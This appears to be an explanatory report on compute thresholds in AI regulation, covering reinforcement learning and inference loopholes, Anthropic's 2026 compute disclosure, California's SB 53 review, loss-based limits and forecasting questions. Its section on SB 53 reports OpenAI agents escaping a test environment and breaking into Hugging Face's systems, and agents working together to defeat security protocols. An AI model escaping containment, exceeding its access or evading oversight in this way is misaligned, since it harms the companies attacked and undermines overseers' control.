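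Measurements of the base models support Epoch AI's account. Pretraining loss measures a model's errors in predicting text before any reinforcement learning. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The scores come from an index that Anthropic compiles, and the test settings differed between models, so small gaps mean little. The 12-point gap between o3 and GPT-4.5 is harder to dismiss, because the model with the higher loss scored better.

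The mismatch may have been largest around the time of GPT-5. Tripling post-training adds only about 2% to a run's total computation when it starts at 1% of the total, but doubles the total when it starts at half. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would take more computation than GPT-4.5, and the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra, nearly 10^27 operations, is about sixteen times as high.

### Computation while answering

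Inference compute, which is used to answer users, grows with the length of the answer. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, a 500-token answer takes about 10^14 FLOP, and an answer with 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 10^16. The longer answer may be much better, but it doesn't add to the model's training compute.

When OpenAI introduced o1, it published two charts, one showing accuracy on AIME rising with training and the other showing it rising with the computation used for each answer. A user can also have a model attempt a problem many times and pick the best result, or give it tools such as a web browser. Epoch AI found that o3 did significantly better with tools than without.

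Under current rules, the operations a model performs to solve a mathematics problem count toward its training compute if it solves the problem during reinforcement learning, but not if it writes the identical solution for a customer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU's threshold, the revoked US executive order and the UK's voluntary code, and finds that none of them addresses inference. The definitions in the American state laws also cover only training.

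Ansari suggests that an ability which needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers directly might need only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or makes repeated attempts. These figures are illustrative, and a hundredfold saving in training compute probably isn't available for every task. The user also has to pay for the extra computation each time the model is used. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that this cost, unlike the cost of training, isn't spread over more users as a model becomes popular. It also finds that the cost of any fixed level of ability falls fast, so price is a temporary barrier.

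Testing a model before release doesn't fully solve the problem. Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some models now keep improving when given far more computation per task than they used in training. An evaluator who spends $100 per task may not know what the model can do with $10,000 per task.

### Proposed repairs

One way to correct the total is to weight each phase differently. Ansari describes a proposal by Watson for a weighted framework that also includes sources of capability other than compute. The weights are hard to choose. If each operation of reasoning training counted ten times, a model with 100 units of pretraining and 10 of reasoning training would have a weighted total of 200. Raising the reasoning training to 100 units would bring the total to 1,100, but nobody has shown that the model's capability would increase nearly as much. The first units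 may bring most of the gain. Epoch AI adds that the value of reasoning training depends on how good the base model and the scoring are, and that researchers don't understand these interactions well. Results in mathematics and coding may not carry over to subjects where answers are hard to check.

A separate threshold for post-training would avoid having to decide how to weigh its compute against that of pretraining, and it would detect a tenfold increase in post-training compute even when the total barely changed. But the threshold would have to be low, which would make it sensitive to the assumptions behind an estimate. Reinforcement learning for Llama-Nemotron Ultra took 140,000 H100-hours. That is 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP at 30% utilisation, but 2.5 × 10^22 to 1.0 × 10^23 at the 5 to 20% that Epoch AI assumes elsewhere. A threshold of 10^23 would cover the model at 30% utilisation and exempt it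 across most of the lower range. Developers can also move work out of the post-training count, for example by fine-tuning on another model's reasoning or by mixing later training material into pretraining.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposes that developers use pretraining loss, which can also be expressed as perplexity, as a shared measure for safety standards. Loss would reflect better pretraining algorithms, which a count of operations misses. But Kaplan objects that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. A limit on loss would therefore encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much models could still improve under such a limit. Among downloadable reasoning models with equally good pretraining, capability scores rose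 about half as fast (95% range 35 to 75%) as those of the best downloadable reasoning models overall. Ivanov doubts that the same can be assumed of the leading companies' models, but if it holds, capping loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

Duties could instead apply when people use a model. Cloud companies could check the identity of heavy users, keep records and cut off dangerous activity. Ansari assesses twenty such mechanisms and finds that fifteen use technology already in commercial service. Privacy is a serious objection, because inspecting people's queries reveals far more about them than inspecting a training run does. Cloud companies also can't control anyone who downloads a model and runs it on their own hardware, and Ansari rates none of the mechanisms adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

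A duty tied to use would also need its own unit, because a chip's arithmetic speed poorly predicts how many answers it can produce. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would restrict all the computing that a company uses to make AI more capable. This removes the need to separate pretraining from reinforcement learning, but someone then has to decide which work improves capabilities and which is safety research or ordinary service to customers. Because companies would have a strong incentive to describe capabilities work as safety research or customer service, Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work by mistake than leave out work that speeds up progress.

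## Claude and California's review in 2026: capable models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. These included models that advanced the frontier, and many took far fewer than 10^26, as the Chinese AI news site 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). California, New York and Illinois all use 10^26 operations to decide which models to regulate. A California Assembly analysis of SB 53 describes the law's targets as developers of "the most powerful and expensive models", implying that the most powerful models are also the most expensive.

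### What the disclosure leaves open

McCandlish didn't give a total for any model or list the ones below the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs on the forum LessWrong, replied to backslashN that Anthropic's strongest public models, Fable and Mythos, could be above the threshold. He thought the later versions of Opus 4 were probably below it, and possibly Opus 5.0 as well.

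The figure includes post-training, but Anthropic hasn't explained how it counts training that several models share. Nesov thinks the company keeps pretraining the same base model between releases. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for a base model and adds 1.5 × 10^25 before each of three releases. The third release took 1.25 × 10^26 operations if counted from the beginning, but only 1.5 × 10^25 if counted from the previous release. Nesov also suspects that Opus 4.8 learned partly from the much larger Mythos 5, whose training may or may not be included in the figure.

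A single model above 10^26 operations is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer under SB 53, but California requires a release report from the company only for models above that threshold.

When Anthropic backed SB 53, it called 10^26 a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, according to IT之家. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. This is partly a guess, since he can't see other companies' figures, and it also makes Anthropic look good. But he admitted that Anthropic would lose some competitive advantage by publishing the information.

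### How far one outside estimate was off

Nesov had guessed that Anthropic first trained the Opus 4 series with about 3 × 10^26 operations. After the disclosure he cut the guess to about a quarter of that.

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Total tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
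| Hardware | about 50,000 H100s | about 25,000 H100s |
| Training compute, by the parameter formula | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP |

Nesov assumes a fixed number of tokens per parameter, so a smaller model also gets less data, and compute falls with the square of model size. Going from 650 billion to 450 billion parameters cuts compute by about half, and halving the tokens per parameter cuts it by half again. The hardware figures also give about a quarter of the compute, since there are half as many chips and each does half as many operations per second.

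He had inferred the model's size partly from the profit margin on serving it to customers. To do this, he had to guess how efficiently the chips run, and he now thinks his guess was too high. Anthropic had also encouraged large guesses. In an early 2025 statement that Willison quotes, it told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wasn't a 10^26 model but that future ones would be "much bigger".

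A fourfold error is ordinary for this kind of estimate, and Epoch AI allows a factor of ten for the records it labels "likely". But this error put the models on the wrong side of the threshold in three state laws. The disclosure covers only 2026, so it doesn't settle whether Epoch AI's own speculative figure of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, is too high.

### How a smaller run can match a larger one

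McCandlish attributes much of the recent improvement in AI to better algorithms. Developers find better ways to arrange a model's parameters, choose its data, adjust it during training and teach it from its own attempts. These improvements, which researchers call algorithmic progress, let developers reach the same result with fewer operations.

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and its methods then become three times as efficient. It can match the old model with:

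3 × 10^26 ÷ 3 = 10^26 operations

SB 53 applies only above 10^26 operations, so it would cover the old model and not the new one, even if the two were equally capable. If the company instead repeated a run of the original size with the new methods, the resulting model would be as capable as one trained with 9 × 10^26 operations using the old methods. Researchers call that figure the new model's effective compute. Using a single multiplier is a simplification, because a new method may help large models more than small ones, or coding more than translation.

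Nesov used nearly the same numbers for a real case. If training Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and methods that became available later in 2026 were about three times as efficient (both figures are guesses), matching it would still take 10^26 operations.

The next table shows how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability would fall below a fixed threshold at different rates of efficiency improvement. It starts with a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today. The Reason Foundation cites the slowest rate, a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. MIRI uses a threefold improvement each year, and the tenfold rate is hypothetical.

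| Gain in efficiency | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 16 months | 5.9 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 4.4 years |
| Threefold a year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| Tenfold a year | 10^25 | 10^24 | 1 year |

McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more algorithmic research, even if training runs hardly grow. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

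backslashN calls the disclosure "really bad news" for treaties that depend on finding large clusters. The example given is Plan A, a proposal under which developers would publish their algorithmic advances while inspectors monitored every cluster big enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less computing than expected, inspectors would have to find smaller clusters. Another commenter concluded that a pause under Plan A couldn't last as long.

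This is a bigger problem for some treaties than for others. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s take about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations. *A Narrow Path* would let a licensed owner have that cluster, because its top speed is just under the paper's ownership limit of 10^19 operations per second. MIRI's draft treaty would monitor any group of more than 16 H100s, so it has far more room for error.

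### What the loss curves add

Two sets of measurements from late 2026 show algorithmic progress more directly. On 22 November, Pachocki published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, plus one unreleased model. Anthropic responded on 4 December with a curve that starts with the first Claude, from 2023.

To calculate loss, a developer gives the model text it hasn't seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. Perplexity is the same quantity in a more intuitive form:

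perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If perplexity falls from 4 to 3, the loss falls from 1.39 to 1.10.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), whose first two authors were Anthropic chief science officer Jared Kaplan and McCandlish, helped persuade the industry that larger runs would keep producing better models. In the paper, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11%. The next tenfold increase lowers it by 11% of a smaller number, so if compute grows at a steady rate and methods stay the same, the loss curve should gradually flatten.

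OpenAI's curve steepened instead. METR, which evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Some of this acceleration probably came from bigger runs. GPT-6 Astra reportedly took about sixteen times as much compute as GPT-4.5, which by the 2020 formula would lower the loss by 13%. The share due to algorithms therefore can't be determined from OpenAI's curve alone. Anthropic's disclosure strengthens the case for algorithms, because most of its models improved without passing 10^26 operations.

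Anthropic's curve also includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心, the November model has a much lower loss than earlier ones and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2. Lorica writes that Pachocki expects a burst of discoveries in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

These results complicate an earlier criticism of compute thresholds. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that AI laws assumed larger pretraining runs were the way to better models, just as evidence was growing that pretraining might be "hitting a wall". He was right that the laws would come under strain, but pretraining did not hit a wall in 2026. Part of the strain came from improvements in pretraining that produced better models with the same number of operations.

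### The Hugging Face incident and SB 53

SB 53 was already in force in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and gained access to Hugging Face's systems. According to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), California's position was that the incident didn't meet the law's reporting threshold. "Threshold" could refer to the size of the model or the seriousness of the harm.

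McCandlish blames the limit of 10^26 operations. SB 53's reporting duty covers incidents involving frontier models, so it didn't apply if the agents ran on a smaller model, however much damage they did. His explanation is second-hand, though, since he works for a competitor and can't see OpenAI's totals.

The definition of harm was probably an obstacle too. According to the National Law Review's summary, a loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law limits that term to risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A break-in to another company's systems that hurt no one would not normally meet either test, even if the model responsible had been trained with 10^27 operations. The developer might still have had to report the incident under another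 clause, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its safety controls.

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 therefore wouldn't necessarily have made the incident reportable. The state would probably have had to change the definition of harm as well.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but by August it was asking California to strengthen the law, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In September Governor Newsom ordered a review. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites as background several apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security protocols.

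### What the review recommends

California's Government Operations Agency published the review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. It consulted the state's Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the recommendations:

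- the state, not the companies, sets baseline safety standards that all AI companies must follow;
- independent organisations test and verify models throughout training, development and deployment;
- companies report more kinds of safety incidents;
- companies have verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state can order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- the state can cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

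Broader incident reporting would deal with SB 53's narrow definition of harm. Ziosi and colleagues, whose report on SB 53 predates the review, also want California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Standards for every AI company would make the compute threshold less important, because they would apply below it too. The state would still have to decide which models need the most expensive testing.

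### Is compute still a useful first filter?

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker argues that fixed thresholds track risk poorly because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Good data, fine-tuning and extra computation when answering can make a small model better than a large one. She recommends thresholds that move as models change, combined with other measures of risk.

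One of Hooker's examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that much smaller models, including Llama 3 8B, outperformed within a year. The gap between these two models is smaller in operations than in parameters. Falcon has 22 times as many parameters, but its developer trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta used about 15 trillion for Llama 3 8B. By the parameter formula, Falcon took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about five times the 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama 3 8B. The example still supports Hooker's argument, but some of the apparent weakness of compute as a measure comes from comparing the models by parameter count.

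Heim and Koessler agree that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. They defend it as a first filter that should trigger notification and closer tests, but they don't want a count of operations alone to determine what safeguards a model needs. On this view, a threshold that catches a weak model does little harm, because the tests will show that the model is weak.

The defence is much weaker for a capable model that the threshold misses, because nobody is required to run the tests that would reveal the mistake. The 2026 evidence concerns this kind of error. California's legislators foresaw part of the problem when they found, in the text reproduced as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", might one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation. That finding does not fully cover the 2026 evidence, because Anthropic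 is a large company and some of the models it described were at the frontier.

Hooker's criticism therefore holds up well when applied to the 10^26 threshold. But compute may still matter. GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of 2026, reportedly took close to 10^27 operations, and Nesov still guesses that Fable 5.0 took more than Opus 4. If most frontier models take between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, a threshold of 10^25 still works as a filter, but 10^26 is too high. However, McCandlish's "considerably less" sets no lower limit, and some capable Claude models could already be close to 10^25.

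### Lower thresholds, loss limits and capability tests

A filter should err on the side of catching too much, which is an argument for Anthropic's threshold of 10^25. In the state laws, the extra burden would be modest because the heaviest duties would still apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Those companies would have more paperwork for their weaker models. But if efficiency triples each year, a legislature that lowered the threshold once would have to lower it again in about two years.

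A limit on loss adjusts automatically for better pretraining. Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but he objects to using it as a limit for three reasons, which 凤凰网科技 reported in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026).

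Two of Kaplan's objections concern reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't measure. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the higher-scoring o3, and it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (the tasks and scoring rules that models practise on) and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan's other objection is that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost.

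That is a serious problem for a law, but less so for a voluntary agreement among companies that let outsiders inspect their training. If a rule is based on loss, the easiest way to comply may be to make the model look bad at its own task, which would not lower a count of operations.

Capability tests come closest to measuring what the laws are about, and they detect progress that a count of operations doesn't. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models.

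Such scores are still too uncertain for a sharp legal limit. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model of November 2025, a score of 154 with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval is about as wide as the gap between o1, at 142.5, and o3, at 149, on Anthropic's scale. Benchmarks also stop being informative once models solve nearly everything in them, and a general score doesn't show whether a model can help make a weapon. Testing for that ability requires specific tests and enough time and computing to get the model's best performance.

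The law firm FBM explains in *California's new roadmap for frontier AI policy* that the state's 2025 expert report describes fixed thresholds as both too narrow and too broad. Under the report's approach, a small model that helps design malicious software would get close attention, while a large one used only for business analytics might not.

The main reason to keep a compute threshold as well as tests is that staff may already be using a model internally by the time it is finished and can be tested. The most defensible arrangement is probably a low threshold above which a developer must notify the state and test during training. The test results would then determine which heavier duties apply. The state would also need the power to apply the rules to a capable model that stayed below the threshold. Loss could help evaluators decide when to test, since a sudden drop is an early sign of a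 stronger model.

Along with loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. None of these depends on how many operations a training run took.

California's legislators have begun to choose among these options. AB 1, introduced on 7 December 2026, would lower SB 53's threshold to 10^25 and place outside evaluators inside companies. A second bill, SB 27, would cap the share of computing that companies can use for AI research and development, and could lead to limits on capability itself. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the two bills carry out the November review's recommendations and in some places go further.

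## A billion-dollar training run: how wording decides a forecast

Legislators who set a threshold need some idea of how many models will pass it in later years, and forecasters try to estimate that number. Forecasters also ask about money. A typical question is "When will a training run first cost $1 billion?", which doesn't specify what counts as the cost.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days. The chips are as fast as H100s, cost $40,000 each, last four years and rent for $2.50 an hour. At 40% utilisation, the run takes about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

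| Measure | Calculation | Amount | At least $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | 100,000 chips × $40,000 | $4 billion | yes |
| Rental cost | 216 million chip-hours × $2.50 | $540 million | no |
| Amortised cost | $4 billion × 90 days ÷ 1,461 days | about $250 million | no |

The rental cost would reach $1 billion if the run lasted 167 days, and the amortised cost would reach it if the run lasted a year. Including servers and networking would roughly double the amortised cost to about $490 million, still below $1 billion. Including experiments could push the rental cost past $1 billion. If the final run accounted for 9.6 to 22.6% of the computing behind the model, as Denain and Wu found for three companies, the whole programme would cost $2.4 billion to $5.6 billion to rent.

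### The 2022 tournament

One question in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was how much money would be "spent on compute" for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 people. Eighty were superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting events, and the rest were experts on subjects related to existential risk. For 2024, the superforecasters' median was $35 million (Hadshar, *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*) and the experts' median was $60 million (Hadshar, *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*).

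"Spent" is ambiguous for a company that owns its chips. "Experiment" may also soon lose its meaning. One forecaster doubted that anyone would still talk about a single AI experiment in 2050, because developers might keep improving the same models bit by bit.

The rules counted unreleased models, but forecasters didn't highlight them. Hadshar couldn't tell whether they thought such models made little difference, overlooked them or misunderstood the rules. Some forecasters argued for a lower forecast because the most expensive experiments might stay secret, which suggests they misunderstood. Unreleased models did matter, because OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before forecasting closed on 31 October. That run had an amortised cost of about $40 million, which was more than the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024, although outsiders couldn't have known this. Some forecasters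 argued that training costs had been stuck at about $10 million for years.

If no authoritative source gave a figure, a panel of experts would decide. For GPT-4 alone, such a panel could have defended $40 million or, if it took "spent" to mean the price of the hardware, $800 million. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 questions that had resolved by then, but gives no result for this question. It found that superforecasters had given the actual outcomes on four AI benchmarks an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

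The forecasts for 2030 were too low however the question is read. Both groups expected the most expensive run of that year to cost about $100 million to $180 million, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, cost about $390 million to train at rental prices. Many forecasters had started from costs at the time and applied a modest multiplier.

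Ajeya Cotra, who wrote an influential 2020 report on AI timelines, may have made the opposite mistake. In 2023 she thought the largest training run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025. The largest known run of 2025, Grok 4's, would have taken about 350 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, which comes to $700 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. But finishing it in six months would have required about 80,000 H100s, which cost $2.4 billion to buy. Her forecast was therefore too high if the cost of a run means renting the chips, but correct if it means buying them.

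### Questions on forecasting sites

Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be* (2023) asks for the cost in millions of dollars, year by year. Metaculus resolved the first year at $178 million. The median forecast was $128 million, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from $60 million to $214 million, so the crowd did fairly well. But $178 million is more than four times GPT-4's amortised cost and less than a quarter of the price of its hardware. A forecaster who understood the industry perfectly could still have missed by using the wrong kind of cost. The answer scale also stops at $1 billion, so forecasters can't distinguish a run that costs slightly more than that from one that costs ten times as much.

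Questions about operations avoid prices, but their wording matters too. Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used* (2021) concerns the largest run that has taken place. A petaFLOPS-day is a quantity of work, not a speed: 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. The word "estimated" in Metaculus' *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP) used* makes the answer depend on published estimates. A secret run could make any answer to the 2021 question wrong, but it wouldn't affect the "estimated" question until somebody published an estimate of it. An exaggerated estimate could, however, settle the "estimated" question at a figure no run had reached.

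A question can also depend on an institution's findings, and the institution may stop making them. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) asked whether the government would find, before 2026, that a model had been trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. The crowd put the chance at 90%. Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump revoked the executive order that required companies to report such runs. The date strongly suggests that the revocation was the reason. The following month xAI released Grok-3, which passed 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, but forecasters got no credit for expecting a run of that size.

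The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) has much more detailed rules. Forecasters predict whether a developer will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027, answering separately for American and other developers. A developer's statement takes precedence over Epoch AI's estimate. If Epoch AI has stopped publishing estimates and the developer says nothing, the organisers will consult experts or other research organisations. The model must be published before the deadline, so one that a company finishes in time but keeps secret doesn't count, though it would have in the 2022 tournament.

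The organisers ignore Epoch AI's confidence labels, which could decide the result for GPT-6 Astra, whose training reportedly took nearly 10^27 operations. Under the rules, a newspaper's figure counts only if it comes from a direct statement by OpenAI, and "nearly" 10^27 would fall just short anyway. If Epoch AI published an estimate of 1.05 × 10^27 FLOP, the answer would be yes, and at 9.5 × 10^26 it would be no. Those answers would stand even with a "speculative" label, which would give either estimate a range from about 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^28. The rules also leave open whether "training compute" includes reinforcement learning or the generation of synthetic data by other models, and either could add the missing few percent.

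Manifold, where people bet play money, has several questions about billion-dollar runs. One of them, *Will any frontier-class model training run be announced*, is about whether a run with a total compute cost above $1 billion will become public by the end of 2026. Acceptable evidence includes a calculation by Epoch AI from the number of operations and the market price of a GPU-hour, which gives a rental cost, and a company's own figure, which might be an amortised cost. The question stood at 55%, but so little play money had been bet on it that the figure means almost nothing.

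Another question on Manifold, about AI companies automating their own research, defines cost more exactly. It counts the market rental cost of the hardware for one discrete run and excludes labour, data and "facility overhead". The last exclusion is hard to apply because chip rental prices already cover the building and its electricity.

In the comments on Manifold's *How many billion dollar AI training runs will occur in 2024?*, people asked what would count. One pointed out that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in 2022 but the public learned of it only in 2023, so even the year of a run can be unclear. Another imagined a $1 billion attempt at GPT-5 that fails, after which OpenAI fixes the errors and starts again. The cost measures don't settle whether that is one run or two. If each attempt cost $600 million instead, they would reach $1 billion only if counted as a single run.

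Forecasters needed similar clarifications around 2019, when they had to ask whether a question about the growth of "AI compute" meant money or operations. It meant the operations used to train one particular system, excluding those used to search for a good design, and the system was dated by its first public announcement.

### The billion-dollar extrapolation and its record

Cottier and colleagues had a clear quantity to forecast, the amortised cost of hardware plus electricity for the final run of a publicly announced model. They started from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023 and applied their growth rate of 2.4-fold a year:

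years to reach $1 billion = log(1,000 ÷ 40) ÷ log(2.4) ≈ 3.7

That gives a date in late 2026, and they wrote that the record would reach about $1 billion by the start of 2027. If they had used purchase price instead, starting from GPT-4's $800 million of hardware and growing 2.5-fold a year, the date would have been the summer of 2023, more than three years earlier.

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have published the cost of a billion-dollar run, so the forecast can only be checked against estimates. A rough estimate of GPT-6 Astra's amortised cost is $500 million, which would make the forecast about twice too high. But the usual error range for such estimates is 0.3 to 4 times, or $150 million to $2 billion in this case, so the forecast may have been right.

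Rental cost is more likely than amortised cost to have passed $1 billion. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit speed, 10^27 operations take about 700 million H100-hours. At the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74 per hour, that is $1.9 billion, or $960 million at 8-bit speed. These figures are only a guide, because OpenAI used newer chips, which cost more per hour but also do more work per hour. The question could plausibly resolve yes for rental cost and no for amortised cost on the same run.

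Lack of money no longer keeps runs below $1 billion. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. Cottier and colleagues cite Amodei's statement that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run in 2024, which they took to mean amortised cost. The estimate for GPT-4.5 suggests his forecast was too early, unless he was including more than the final run.

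This kind of extrapolation is crude but hard to beat. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, on the resolved questions from the 2022 tournament, neither individual forecasters nor the group median did better than a simple continuation of the current trend.

The trend in purchase prices leads to much larger sums. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading system in 2030 will have two million chips and hardware worth $200 billion. If the hardware lasted four years and a developer used all of it for a 90-day training run, the run's share of the purchase price would be about $12 billion. A headline about a "$200 billion AI" would therefore overstate the cost of the run about sixteenfold.

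### How many models will pass a threshold

Officials planning for the EU's duties need to know how many models will cross a compute threshold more than they need to know when. In 2025 Kumar and Manning forecast, with 90% confidence, that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. They expected 45 to 148 models to exceed 10^26 FLOP. They started from Epoch AI's database, which had compute estimates for more than 450 notable models. They then modelled different ways future releases might be spread between small and large runs, and counted how many would exceed each threshold.

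Epoch AI used a simpler extrapolation to project about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It counts only publicly announced models that meet its notability criteria and involve a new training run. A small update to an existing model therefore doesn't add to the count, though a law might treat it as a separate model.

In both forecasts, each year adds more models than the year before. A small example shows why. Suppose developers release ten models a year trained with between a tenth and all of the largest run's compute, ten more with between a hundredth and a tenth, and so on down. Suppose also that the largest run's compute grows fivefold each year. If a fixed threshold starts at a tenth of the largest run, ten new models exceed it in the first year. A year later the largest run is fifty times the threshold, and 17 new models exceed the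 threshold. The next two years add 24 and 31, for a total of 82 models in four years, although developers release no more models per year than before.

A threshold that stays at a tenth of the largest run includes ten new models every year. The threshold rises as fast as the largest run grows, so the count depends only on how many developers keep close to the leader. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for this kind of threshold was 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. Forecasting questions can define a "leading lab" the same way, for example as one that has trained a model within a factor of 100 of the largest run in the past two years.

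This count is steadier, but its threshold depends entirely on the estimate for one run. If the largest run is GPT-6 Astra's, at a reported 10^27 FLOP, a threshold of one-tenth is 10^26. If officials don't trust that report and use Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 instead, the threshold falls by half and several more models may be above it. With a fixed threshold, a mistake about GPT-6 Astra would change the count by at most one.

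### When an estimate changes after the answer

Most counts of large models rely on outside estimates, which get revised. The clearest recent reason for a revision is Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations. Suppose a site asked whether there would be more than 25 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of November 2026, and a database listed 28, six of them Claude models. On 1 December the site would have answered yes. If the database then removed four of the six because of the disclosure, the count would fall to 24 and the right answer would have been no.

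In practice, nobody could make the correction so precisely, because Anthropic didn't name the models below the threshold. The database's editors would know that some of the six were wrong but not which ones. A rule that puts developers' statements first doesn't help much when a statement gives no figure for any particular model.

The disclosure also gives a reason to lower both forecasts for 10^26 FLOP, though by an unknown amount. If past estimates were too high, the forecasts started from too many large runs. The forecasts also assume that leading developers' runs keep growing past fixed thresholds, but Anthropic released some of the most capable models of 2026 without passing 10^26. Forecasts for 10^25 are less affected, since a model that turns out to have taken 7 × 10^25 operations instead of 3 × 10^26 is still above that threshold.

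Counting every model whose central estimate is above the threshold hides much of this uncertainty. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the possible errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure is above 10^26 is only about 58%. If ten models each had a speculative estimate of 8 × 10^25, a simple count would be zero, but four or five of them would probably be above the threshold. Adding up each model's probability of being above the threshold gives a better count. Its error range should still be wide, because estimates for one company's models tend to be wrong in the same direction, as Nesov's guesses for the Opus 4 series were.

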